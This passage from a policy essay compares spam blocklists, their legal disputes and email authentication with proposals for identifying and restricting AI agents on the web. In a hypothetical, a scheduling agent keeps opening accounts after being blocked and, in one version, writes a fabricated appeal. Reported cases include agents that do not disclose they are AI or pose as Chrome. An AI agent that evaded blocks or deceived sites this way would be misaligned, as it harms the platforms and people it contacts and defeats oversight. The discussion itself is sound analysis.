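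Address sharing has become more common as unused addresses have run out. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) describes how Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, trained a program to recognise addresses that an internet provider shares among hundreds or thousands of customers. On average, Cloudflare classed 7% of requests from these addresses as automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Yet the websites it serves limited the request rate of shared addresses three times as often, probably because each address combined the requests of so many people.

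Rate limits are milder than blocklists, but both penalise innocent users when many people share one address. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers in Africa and much of Asia have to put more customers behind each address. A rule that treats every address alike is therefore harder on people in poorer countries.

### Why the lists worked, and where they stopped working

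The early blocklists had a large effect on spammers who sent from fixed addresses. A lookup required almost no resources, and subscribers could refuse a message without anyone's permission. In the August 2026 thread that included Ramasubramanian, Massar argued that blocklists still work faster than complaints. A host can answer every complaint and close the customer's account, then let the same customer return under another name. But blocklisted addresses lose their value no matter who rents them.

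Spammers responded by sending through other people's badly configured mail servers. Maintainers began listing those servers too, and in 2006 Ramachandran and Feamster reported that blocklists had nearly ended the practice. A misconfigured server stays at the same address until somebody repairs it, which gives maintainers time to find it.

With the rise of botnets, blocklist operators no longer had that time. Ramachandran and Feamster compared the addresses of machines infected with a program called Bobax against their collection of spam. More than 65% of the infected machines that sent mail to their domain did so only once, and nearly 75% were active there for less than two minutes. Sinha and colleagues later also found that, of the 67,442 outside sources missed by all the blocklists they studied, only 100 sent the university 20 or more spam messages.

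Even so, sharing helped more than Ramachandran and Feamster had expected. The Bobax machines were more likely to be on a blocklist than the average spam source, probably because they had already sent mail to other domains. The lists did much worse against a small group of spammers who announced routes to large blocks of addresses that were not theirs, sent mail from scattered addresses within them, and then withdrew the routes. Half of the addresses they sent from were on none of the eight lists.

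If an identifier costs *c* to replace and carries *n* messages before subscribers start refusing it, each delivered message costs the spammer *c*/*n*. A blocklist raises that cost by reducing *n*, but this hardly matters if *c* is close to zero, as it is when the spammer uses other people's infected machines. A domain costs a few dollars, but a spammer can advertise it from thousands of infected machines at once, so it may pay for itself in the hours before it is blocklisted.

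Blocking also moves abuse elsewhere. Another contributor to the August 2026 thread observed that abusers use addresses listed on an email blocklist for other purposes, such as creating accounts in bulk, or send their spam through messaging and social media platforms instead. An AI agent that already has accounts on several platforms can switch between them without new software.

### What an agent blocklist would list

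A blocklist for agents would need an identifier that subscribers can see, that is hard for the operator to replace, and that few innocent people share. Each of the obvious candidates does not meet at least one of these requirements.

| What the list names | How easily the operator can replace it | Innocent parties who share it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server address | Easily, by renting another server | Few on a dedicated server, possibly thousands at a shared address | Any service the agent connects to |
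| Domain | Easily, for a few dollars | Few if the operator owns it, many if it belongs to a public mail service | Mail providers, and platforms where the agent posts links |
| Platform account | Easily, unless the platform checks new users | Usually nobody | One platform |
| Signing key | At almost no cost, unless somebody checks who gets one | Nobody, or all the customers of a service that signs for them | Platforms that check signatures |
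| Vendor account | With more trouble, since it needs a means of payment and perhaps an identity check | The operator's other agents, or a reseller's customers | The vendor |
| Model | Easily, by changing a setting or downloading another | Everyone else who uses the model | The vendor, but rarely a platform |

Blocking IP addresses would work about as well for agents as it does for spam. It is reasonable when an agent has a server to itself. But many agents run at large cloud companies, whose address ranges Massar calls "unblockable" because so many other customers use them. An agent on a home computer would share its address with the owner's neighbours.

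Platform accounts are the most precise of these identifiers but the least useful to share, because the agent uses different names on different platforms. The forum and the code host would have to share an identifier both can see, such as the server's address.

An agent can sign its requests with a signing key, a secret code that lets platforms check that the requests all come from the same holder. Platforms could use the key to recognize an agent even when it moves to another platform or address. But an operator whose key is on a blocklist can generate a new one or stop signing, so the list has an effect only if platforms treat unknown and unsigned agents worse than established ones.

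The vendor account, when there is one, is probably the best thing to block, though platforms would have to rely on the vendor to do it. Vendors could also share a list of the customers they have suspended, which would stop an operator from moving to a competitor. However, a firm listed by mistake could lose access to every major model at once.

Listing a model would harm all its other users, just as withdrawing it would, and the operator could switch to another model in minutes.

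### The weekend with a blocklist

Suppose that by seven on Friday evening the scheduling agent has written to enough spam traps for a maintainer to add its server to a blocklist. The agent has sent about 660 of its 40,000 messages, and mail providers that subscribe to the list start refusing the rest. No abuse desk could be expected to act that fast. But the agent may not write to any spam traps, because it looks for firms that might buy scheduling software and could skip an address that doesn't seem to belong to one.

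If the forum and the code host also check new users' addresses against the blocklist, they can turn the agent away when it tries to open another account from the same server. No one else uses the server, so for now the entry harms no other customer.

The agent reads the refusals, and a refusal may link to a form for requesting removal. The agent could fill in the form and say that the problem has been fixed. If the maintainer removes addresses on request, the agent's mail would then get through until it reached the spam traps again. The agent could also sign up with a company that sends bulk mail for thousands of firms. Listing that company's servers would block the other firms' mail too.

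In version one, the owner repairs the message counter on Monday morning, but the firm's address may stay on the blocklist. Ramanathan and colleagues found that addresses stayed listed for nine days on average, so the firm's invoices and replies to customers could go undelivered for another week. This is a harsh penalty for a careless mistake, though the blocklist's maintainer could shorten it by removing the entry promptly.

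In version two, the operator gives up the server as soon as the refusals begin and rents another with a clean address. If the replacement costs five dollars and also lasts an hour before a maintainer lists it, the operator pays less than a cent per message. Meanwhile, the hosting provider rents the old address to a new customer, and the blocklist's subscribers refuse that customer's mail until the entry expires.

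## The power of blocklist operators and the limits on it

If the scheduling firm's server stays on a blocklist after Monday's repair, its owner may well question the maintainer's right to keep it there. The maintainer holds no public office and has no contract with the firm, but a popular list can cut a sender off from much of the world's email. Vixie and Rand ran their Real-time Blackhole List (RBL) through a non-profit company, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). In December 2000, Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* repeated an estimate that the 20,000 companies using the list controlled 40% of all email accounts.

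### The case for private lists

Defenders of blocklists argue that a listing is only an opinion until a subscriber acts on it. A former MAPS employee wrote in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001) that MAPS could not intervene between two sites unless one of them invited it. Defenders also argue that an internet provider is free to refuse traffic because its equipment and connections are private property, as Brown (1998) told NANOG's members in *Black Hole Vixie/RBL*. And if a maintainer lists people carelessly, subscribers can switch to a better list.

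David Post, a law professor at Temple University, thought the internet could make many of its rules this way. In *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace*, he described MAPS as coordinating a group boycott and asked how far people should rely on such boycotts. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, Post (2000) found them a perfectly reasonable way to make policy. He compared the internet's rules to English, which shapes how people live together but develops through its speakers' separate choices, with no legislature deciding its grammar. He would likewise let networks choose among many lists.

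The "Larry" of the title is Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, who had called the people behind such lists vigilantes in his column *The Spam Wars* (1998). Lessig thought that decisions about how the internet works are choices between values, so people should make them together and be able to disagree without being punished. Under a boycott, a network that disagrees with the list's maintainer about what counts as spam may end up on the list.

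Post also thought Lessig too readily assumed commerce would impose a single set of rules on everyone. In a 1999 class at Harvard, he said he would be more concerned if there were only one list. Vixie, who was also there, expected the lists to consolidate.

### Who chooses the list

Notes from that class, the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, record an objection from MIT's network manager that internet providers subscribe to a list and then impose it on their customers. Anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband had to buy it from one company, and if that company used the list, the manager argued, its customers had no way to avoid it. Post answered that people could choose another provider or get their email separately, from a service such as Hotmail. Jonathan Zittrain, who argued Lessig's side in his absence, doubted that customers knew enough about filtering to choose,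 and Post replied that voters are badly informed too.

Post's answer works better for recipients than for senders. A recipient who knows that mail is missing can move to a provider with different filters, but a sender cannot choose the recipient's provider. In June 1998, MAPS listed Microsoft for the second time, blocking mail servers at its internet service, MSN, because they relayed mail for strangers and spammers were using them. According to *RBL Update* (Vixie, 1998), Microsoft first moved its relays to new addresses. Its support staff told a customer who could not email a relative that MSN could do nothing and that the receiving network would have to remove the block.

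After three and a half days Microsoft gave in and promised to close the relays, and MAPS removed the entry before Microsoft had finished closing them. MSN customers whose mail had been returned were still sending MAPS about two complaints a minute.

The boycott got one of the world's largest companies to fix a real fault within days, which an ordinary complaint would probably not have done. But the people whose mail bounced had not caused the fault and could not repair it. Vixie admitted he had worried that the listing was a mistake until he saw what Microsoft was telling its customers. That may have been a good reason to be angry with Microsoft, but it was not evidence about the relays.

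Vixie's post also mentions a business that lost a contract for a leased line because its customer mistook it for a spammer. The customer had looked up the business's address on the list without first reversing the numbers, so it got a match for a different address. Vixie offered to intercede, but it was too late. Calling a listing an opinion does not help someone in that position, because other people treat it as a fact.

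### Listing the neighbours

In 2000 MAPS blocklisted six blocks of IP addresses, about 1,500 in all, that belonged to the web host Media3. Some of Media3's customers sold software for sending bulk email and collecting email addresses. MAPS said Media3 refused to make its customers stop advertising their websites through spam, which Media3 denied. According to Slashdot, MAPS did not claim that any of the 1,500 IP addresses had sent spam.

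One of the listed sites belonged to Peacefire, a group that campaigned for teenagers' free speech and against web filters. Others belonged to the town of Cary in North Carolina and to two romance novelists. Most subscribers used the list only to refuse mail, so their users could still visit these sites. But users of networks that took the routing feed could not. Slashdot reported that these networks included AboveNet, which carried traffic for other internet providers. One reader commented that even their own provider could not change what AboveNet blocked. Peacefire learned of the listing from confused visitors, although Vixie had said in 1998 that MAPS always contacted a site's owner first.

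MAPS openly sought to make Media3 change its policy. Vixie had conceded in a 1997 interview that blocking a host because of a customer's website was "censorship of something that isn't spam". The argument for such blocking is that a host may ignore complaints until they cost it business. The Dutch hosting company took Spamhaus far more seriously than individual complainants. MAPS also wanted Media3 to feel pressure from its innocent customers, who could take their business elsewhere.

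Even so, the defence that a listing is only an opinion fits the Peacefire case poorly, because an opinion about an address concerns what that address has done, and MAPS had no complaint about Peacefire's address. Disclosing broad listings to subscribers, as Lewis and Sergeant require, would give Peacefire no way to object.

### Why a bad list can keep its subscribers

Subscribers sometimes restrain a maintainer. Vixie wrote that whenever MAPS listed something large, some of them asked whether he was crazy. Large subscribers can also overrule individual entries. After MAPS listed the polling firm Harris Interactive in 2000, Harris sued MAPS along with AOL, Microsoft and other companies that used the list. The listing's effect came mostly from AOL and Microsoft, which agreed to accept Harris's mail while it was still listed. In Internet News' *Jabs Traded, Slugfest Ends*, a Harris executive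 said this let the firm reach 98.3% of its 6.6 million panel members.

Subscribers do not notice most mistakes so easily, because the sender sees the refusal but the recipient may never know that anyone wrote. In the Harvard class, MIT's network manager described how an automated list called ORBS kept listing MIT because of insecure machines on its campus. Some companies responded by making an exception for MIT and refusing everyone else on the list. Such exceptions help famous senders, while a small firm with the same problem would stay blocked. They also remove the complaints most likely to make a subscriber reconsider the list.

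Competition does not limit a maintainer's power over subscribers who have forgotten that they use the list, and some don't notice even when a list has closed. In 2008, mail servers were still querying the address Vixie had set up for the Blackhole List in 1997, although it no longer published any data. Another engineer suggested marking every address as bad, so that administrators would notice and fix their settings. Other maintainers had closed lists that way. Vixie refused because it would bounce the mail of people who had nothing to do with the problem. He wrote that he would rather put up with the queries, since he had known that the list was a lifetime commitment.

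### What the lawsuits settled

Vixie told the Harvard class that he had expected someone to sue him quickly, so that the courts would decide what Congress would not. MAPS's website had a link titled "How to Sue MAPS", according to Chief Marketer's *Cease Fire*. The email marketer Yesmail filed the first suit in July 2000. It objected to MAPS's demand for double opt-in, which requires people who sign up for a mailing list to confirm their subscription before they receive anything more.

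| Company | First ruling | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|
| Yesmail, email marketer | A court temporarily stopped MAPS from listing it | Both sides agreed to lift the order and negotiate |
| Harris Interactive, polling firm | A court refused to order its removal | Harris dropped the suit and later adopted double opt-in, and MAPS removed it |
| Exactis, email marketer | A court temporarily stopped MAPS from listing it, then granted an injunction | MAPS agreed not to block it except on agreed terms |
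| Media3, web host | A court refused an injunction | MAPS removed its mail servers under a confidential settlement |

Internet News' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001) reports several of these results, but they do not establish a general rule. McCullagh's *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (2001) reports that the Media3 court doubted that calling the company "spam-friendly" was defamatory, because the statement appeared to be accurate. That protects a maintainer who tells the truth about a host, but it does not settle what the maintainer may do to the host's other customers. A listing could also do serious damage before any court acted. Computerworld's *E-mail marketer settles suit against MAPS* reports that being listed effectively shut Exactis down for two days.

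A five-year suit against Spamhaus also left the question unanswered. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, based in Britain, first denied that the court had jurisdiction and then stopped defending itself. Its lawyers withdrew mid-hearing, according to CircleID's *Spamhaus Appeal*. The judge therefore ruled for e360 by default, issued an injunction and awarded $11,715,000 based on a statement by e360's owner, David Linhardt.

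When Spamhaus did not comply with the injunction, e360 asked the court to have Spamhaus's domain suspended. The judge refused in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006) because suspension would have stopped all of Spamhaus's lawful activity at that domain as well as the conduct he had prohibited. He considered that penalty out of proportion to the offence.

In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out both the damages and the injunction. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2007), e360 would have had to prove that it was not a spammer to win a new injunction. Linhardt's estimate of the loss rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million at trial, and was $30 million by the closing argument. The judge awarded only $27,000, for one month's revenue from three customers, plus a dollar for each of two other claims. On the final appeal, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus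 Project* (Hamilton, 2011) cut the award to three dollars because e360 had shown lost revenue but not lost profit.

Because Spamhaus had lost by default, no court examined whether e360 sent spam or what a maintainer owes to the people it lists. Hamilton observed that Spamhaus itself did not block any email. It gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages other companies had refused. Even an innocent firm would therefore struggle to prove its losses, and few could afford five years of litigation. The threat of a large award could also make a careful volunteer give up a useful list.

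### The operators' own rules

Lewis and Sergeant wrote their 2012 guide partly to prevent such disputes. They say a maintainer should answer a removal request within two days and must answer within seven, unless it has already told the person asking that further discussion won't help. The conditions for removal should match the reasons for listing, and a maintainer should not add new conditions once the person has met the original ones. It should also record why it made each entry, preferably in public, though it can hide details such as the location of spam traps.

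The guide bans fees for removal, including compulsory donations to charity, because they look like extortion even when the maintainer is honest. A maintainer closing its list must give notice, preferably at least a month, and must not mark every internet address as bad.

Lewis and Sergeant recommend "no questions asked" removal for automated lists that detect abuse quickly. Anyone can have an address removed at once, and the list adds it again if the abuse continues. The maintainer can limit repeated requests to prevent misuse. Under this policy, mistaken listings do less harm, and the maintainer avoids arguments about whether a sender is sincere.

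Nobody can enforce these rules, because the guide records the consensus of a research group and is not an internet standard. It permits "spite listings", entries for people who have insulted the maintainer, as long as the published criteria mention them. It relies mainly on mail administrators to keep blocklists in check, and advises them to read a list's policies, try the list out and ask what peers think of it. Harris could get AOL's attention by suing it, but most people on a list have no influence over the administrators who use the list.

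### What a list of agents would need

Suppose vendors and platforms shared a list of operators whose agents had caused harm. There are far fewer big model vendors than there were email providers in 2000, so one list they all followed would come close to the single list that worried Post. Its maintainer would need stricter rules than those Lewis and Sergeant proposed.

The first requirement is evidence that someone else can check. For the scheduling agent, a platform could submit the messages with their times and the account that sent them, and the vendor could compare these with its log. One platform's accusation might justify a temporary limit, but a shared listing should need confirmation from the vendor or from a second platform with its own evidence. Otherwise a competitor could get an innocent firm listed with a single convincing complaint. The list should also name only the responsible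 operator. If the maintainer listed a vendor's other customers to pressure the vendor, those customers would be in Peacefire's position.

A blocklist maintainer cannot always warn an agent's owner before listing the agent. The scheduling agent, for example, keeps sending messages while its owner is away. But the maintainer can tell the owner what happened and how to appeal when it lists the agent, by phone and email. Platforms that refuse the agent should also name the list, as many mail servers already do. With such notice, Peacefire would have known why its visitors could not reach it.

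Someone other than the person who made an entry should hear appeals against it. MAPS came close to this, since any member of its board could remove an entry even if another disagreed. Entries should also expire unless the maintainer has new evidence, because an operator may change its software or stop using the agent.

Lawsuits would discourage careless listings, but a blocklist maintainer that had to pay for every honest mistake might list almost nobody. Holding maintainers liable for breaking their published rules or ignoring an appeal would make more sense. They should also record which services use the list, so that a wrongly listed operator can find out where it lost business.

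### When the agent belongs to a person

A person whose email bounces can usually telephone or write from another account. But someone may rely on one agent to order groceries, file a tax return and answer letters, and if every service follows a blocklist that includes the agent, all three could stop on the same day. If taxes are due that day, a later apology will not undo the harm. The loss is worse for someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use.

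The judge's refusal to suspend Spamhaus's domain suggests that a restriction should stop the conduct that caused the harm and leave lawful activity alone where possible. An agent that has pestered strangers could lose the ability to contact new people but still buy food and file forms. Services that follow the list should also let the agent's user do the task without an agent. Blocking only new contacts would not be enough when the abuse consists of fraudulent orders or false filings, because the list would then need to stop the agent from ordering or filing.

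Narrow restrictions also make mistakes less costly, because a wrongly listed person who can still shop and file has time to appeal.

### The careless firm appeals

In version one, suppose the list's operator adds the scheduling firm on Friday night, and the firm's vendors and platforms refuse everything its agents do. The owner finds the notice at eight on Monday morning. The firm cannot honestly dispute the evidence, because the agent did send the messages and open new accounts after services blocked it. The firm argues that its message counter failed, that it has since fixed the counter, and that the listing also stops a second agent, which sends its invoices.

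Under Lewis and Sergeant's timetable, the firm should get an answer by Wednesday but might wait until the following Monday, which is slow for a business that cannot send invoices. The maintainer could unblock the invoicing agent the same morning, since nobody has complained about it. The maintainer could then ask for evidence of the repair and let the scheduling agent resume under a vendor-enforced limit of 200 messages a day. The maintainer would not need to decide whether the owner was sincere, because if the agent exceeded the limit, the vendor would stop it and the maintainer could restore the entry without a new investigation.

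In version two, the operator could have its agent write an equally plausible appeal with fabricated evidence of a repair. With no vendor to enforce a limit, the maintainer would have good reason to keep the entry until platforms could enforce one. But the operator has little need to appeal, because it can abandon the listed name and invent another. A slow appeal would mainly punish the careless firm, whose customers know its name.

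## Authenticated senders, signed agents and reputation

Blocklists and appeals work better when a receiver can be sure who sent a message or request. But proof of the sender establishes only identity, which people often confuse with authorisation and reputation. Authorisation is whether the sender may do what they are trying to do, and reputation is how they have behaved so far.

A forum might know that a request comes from the scheduling firm's agent, allow agents to read posts but not to message members, and have forty complaints about that agent on file. None of these facts follows from the others. A spammer can have a genuine identity, and an agent with no record may be harmless. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, thought much of the discussion covered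 problems that internet engineers had worked on for decades. Email operators have probably gone furthest in solving them.

### Tying an email to a domain

Three standards now let a receiving server check the domain in a message as well as the connecting IP address. Suppose a message arrives from 192.0.2.10 and shows sales@example.com as its sender.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a DNS record listing the IP addresses that may send the domain's mail. During delivery, the sending server gives a return address for failure notices. The receiving server looks up the list for that address's domain and checks whether it includes the sending server's IP address. But readers rarely see the return address, so a spammer can pass the check by using their own domain there and still put a bank's domain on the visible "From" line. SPF also tends to fail when someone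 forwards legitimate mail, because the forwarding server is not on the list.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs a message's text and some of its headers with a private key. The signature names a domain, and the receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS to check it. The signature remains valid after forwarding as long as nobody alters the signed parts. Here too, the domain in the signature may differ from the one the reader sees.

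The third standard, DMARC, links these checks to the "From" line. A message passes only if the domain on that line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to deliver failing messages anyway, treat them as suspicious or reject them, and can request reports on the results. Strict policies can block legitimate mail. A mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature and sends from its own server, so a member's post may fail both checks. After Yahoo asked receivers in April 2014 to reject all failing mail, its users' posts to mailing lists began to bounce.

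Once receivers could verify a domain, they could keep a record of its behaviour. That record still applies if a spammer rents a new server but keeps the domain. Receivers can also block a spammer's domain without refusing mail from other firms that use the same bulk-mail company's servers. But the checks establish only that a domain's owner approved the message, so a spammer who buys a domain and sets up all three standards correctly will pass.

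### The bulk-sender rules

For years, senders could skip these standards and still expect most of their mail to arrive. The largest mailbox providers then made them compulsory for bulk senders.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses |
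| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, honoured within two days | One click, honoured within two days | A working link recommended |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No published limit |

The DMARC requirement is mild, because a bulk sender can meet it with a policy of asking receivers to do nothing about failures. Even so, Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This shows that senders adopted the standards, but not that people received less spam, since spammers can adopt them too.

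Critics complain that such rules favour large senders. A big company has staff to configure its domains, and a bulk-mail service does much of the work for firms that hire one, but someone who runs a small mail server has to do it alone. The written rules are easier on small senders, because Google requires only SPF or DKIM from anyone below the threshold. The complaint is more convincing about reputation. A server that sends ten messages a day gives a receiver very little to judge, so its mail may go to the spam folder even when it passes every check. Carlos Fenollosa made a similar complaint in 2022, before the new rules, and blamed an oligopoly of large providers in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years I have thrown in the towel*.

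### When a bad name is worth abandoning

Receivers distrust unfamiliar senders because a sender with a bad record can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick modelled this problem with a large population of players who repeatedly meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat would start again under a new name after each offence. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

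Suppose an agent with a good name earns its operator $10 a day, and platforms refuse an agent with a bad name for 30 days. Waiting out the penalty costs the operator $300 in lost earnings. If a new name costs $5 and platforms trust it immediately, the operator saves $295 by abandoning the old one. If platforms instead restrict every new name so that it earns only $1 a day at first, switching costs $68 when the restrictions last a week and $275 when they last 30 days. Keeping the bad name is cheaper only if the restrictions last at least 33 days.

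In general, abandoning a bad name is profitable whenever *c* + *t*(*g* − *n*) is less than *pg*, where a good name earns *g* a day, a new name costs *c* and earns *n* a day during a trial of *t* days, and the penalty on a bad name lasts *p* days. If names are nearly free, platforms therefore have to treat strangers almost as harshly as known offenders. An honest newcomer in this example loses $270 over 30 days.

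Platforms could raise *c* instead. An entry fee of $300 would let them trust newcomers at once, but it would shut out people who have little to gain, such as someone who wants an agent to post one question. Friedman and Resnick also suggested a free name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary would issue each person a single pseudonym for a given activity, using encryption so that even the intermediary could not tell whose it was. The intermediary would have to recognise a person who applies twice, which is harder with software because anyone can copy it.

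### Whether agents disclose themselves

Agents on the web are about where email was before authentication. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to act with little supervision, be available to the public, do general work, and have either many users or a prominent developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

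For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI system. Seven publish a stable user-agent string (the label a program sends to websites to describe itself) and the IP addresses they use. Six use Chrome-like labels and home or local IP addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

The first figure shows that most developers have not documented what their agents disclose. The index treats it as evidence that most agents don't disclose themselves, but the researchers did not test any agent's behaviour. Makers of business software often leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent, so practice may vary between customers. Because the index covers popular products, it doesn't measure how common disclosure is among agents that people build for themselves.

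An older way for websites to give automated visitors instructions is a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that programs should leave alone and can name particular programs. It works only if the visitor reads the file and obeys. Kim, Bock and colleagues tested this in *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025) by changing the rules on their university's sites and studying 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file at all. The bots were mostly programs that collect pages, so the results may not apply to agents that run errands for a user. Some developers think the file shouldn't apply to such agents. Perplexity, for example, argues that its assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for someone. Only six agents in the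 index have documents stating that their crawlers respect robots.txt.

### A signed web request

A user-agent string is as easy to forge as the sender address of an email. Web Bot Auth, a design that an IETF working group adopted on 1 September 2026, would give web requests something like DKIM. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator or provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address, for example on signer.example.com. When the agent requests a page from origin.example.com, its program adds three headers.

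| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the site can find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key made it |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature must cover the name of the site and the address of the key. The first time a request gives that address, the site fetches the public key and stores a copy. It then checks the signature and the expiry time, which in the draft's example is about three hours after signing. If both are valid, the request came from somebody who holds the matching private key. The site can then log, limit, admit or block requests that use that key address, much as it would with an IP address.

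The identifier is the web address rather than the key, so an honest operator can replace an old key without losing its reputation. A hostile operator can put the address of an honest firm's agent in a request, but it cannot produce a valid signature and so cannot impersonate the agent.

A basic signature doesn't cover the page requested or the text sent, so anyone who captures a signed request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. An agent that posts messages should therefore sign a digital fingerprint of each message, but the draft does not require this. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from the web address where it is published and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy.

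Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature in their design doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this because it is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. It also allows keys at any path on a website, so the owner of one domain could create hundreds of identifiers at no extra cost, and sites would treat them as separate unless they judged the whole domain together.

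Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly everything people do in their browsers, and Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature either. Gmail can reject bulk mail that lacks authentication because honest bulk senders have adopted it, but an online shop that rejected unsigned requests today would lose almost all its customers.

Agent operators are adopting signatures slowly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that the bot-detection company DataDome found Meta had begun signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October 2026. Meta did not announce the change, and few of Muse's requests were signed.

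A signature from a service as large as Muse also covers too many people at once. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that a website sees the agent service but not the user behind it. If one user sends abuse through the service, the site may have to block all the others too. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes one remedy, a Hashed User ID, which is a code that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. But a code that stays the same across sites carries the same tracking risk as an agent ID, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people.

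Sites will also have to judge each agent for themselves. The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter* excluded sharing reputation between sites from the group's scope, along with identifying an agent's user. It also warned against creating new "choke points" that would control who may run a bot. The history of blocklists suggests that a central reputation service could easily become one. But without such a service, a code host won't know that a forum has just blocked an agent.

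### Limiting an agent without naming it

Some engineers and campaigners worry more about what sites will do once they can reliably identify agents. In an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central value of an open internet. A site that can recognise every visitor's software can refuse a competitor's price checker or a critic's research tool as easily as a spammer.

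*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to limit automated traffic without learning who sent it. An agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the agent's operator meets a published condition, such as being a registered company or paying $100. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement.

When the agent first visits a site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor and has not already used it at this site during the current period, which might be a day. The proof includes a code calculated from the endorsement, the site's domain and the date. If the agent tries to use the endorsement again at the same site on the same day, the code will be the same, so the site can refuse it.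 The code is different at another site, so two sites cannot tell that the same agent visited both.

If the proof is valid, the site gives the agent a credential that allows a fixed number of requests, which the site can't link to each other. The code works like Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable name, except that it lasts only a short time and there is a separate one for each site.

| | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
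|---|---|---|
| What the site learns | The web address of the agent's key | Which anchor endorsed the agent |
| Can the site limit one agent's requests? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it block one agent for good? | Yes, until the agent changes address | No |
| Can sites compare notes on an agent? | Yes, but the protocol provides no means | No |
| What limits new identities | Nothing in the protocol | The anchor's conditions |
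| Standing | Working-group draft, version 00, expires 5 March 2027 | Individual draft, version 01, expires 20 January 2027 |

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the anonymity has drawbacks. A site cannot keep a list of banned agents or audit what a particular agent did. Some kinds of misuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, will be harder to notice. If an anchor registers anyone cheaply, one operator can collect many endorsements. A site can refuse the anchor, but that also shuts out the anchor's honest customers, much as blocklisting a whole hosting provider does. The draft is at an early stage and carries a disclaimer that it has not yet had much security analysis.

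The two designs suit different kinds of harm. A small website overloaded by thousands of crawlers may need only a limit on each visitor, and it has no reason to know their names. A forum whose members receive fraudulent offers needs a lasting identifier so that it can exclude the sender. The people behind the designs don't treat them as rivals. Meunier co-wrote both the Web Bot Auth draft and the architecture on which Rescorla and Barnes build.

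### Amazon v. Perplexity

Neither design settles whether a site may insist on knowing that its visitor is an agent. The best-known dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in Assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that the company had tried to conceal Comet's activity by misidentifying it as Google Chrome. A browser can have an honest reason to resemble Chrome, because some websites display properly only in browsers they recognise. But according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

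Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, holding that the Assistant probably needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had given theirs. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

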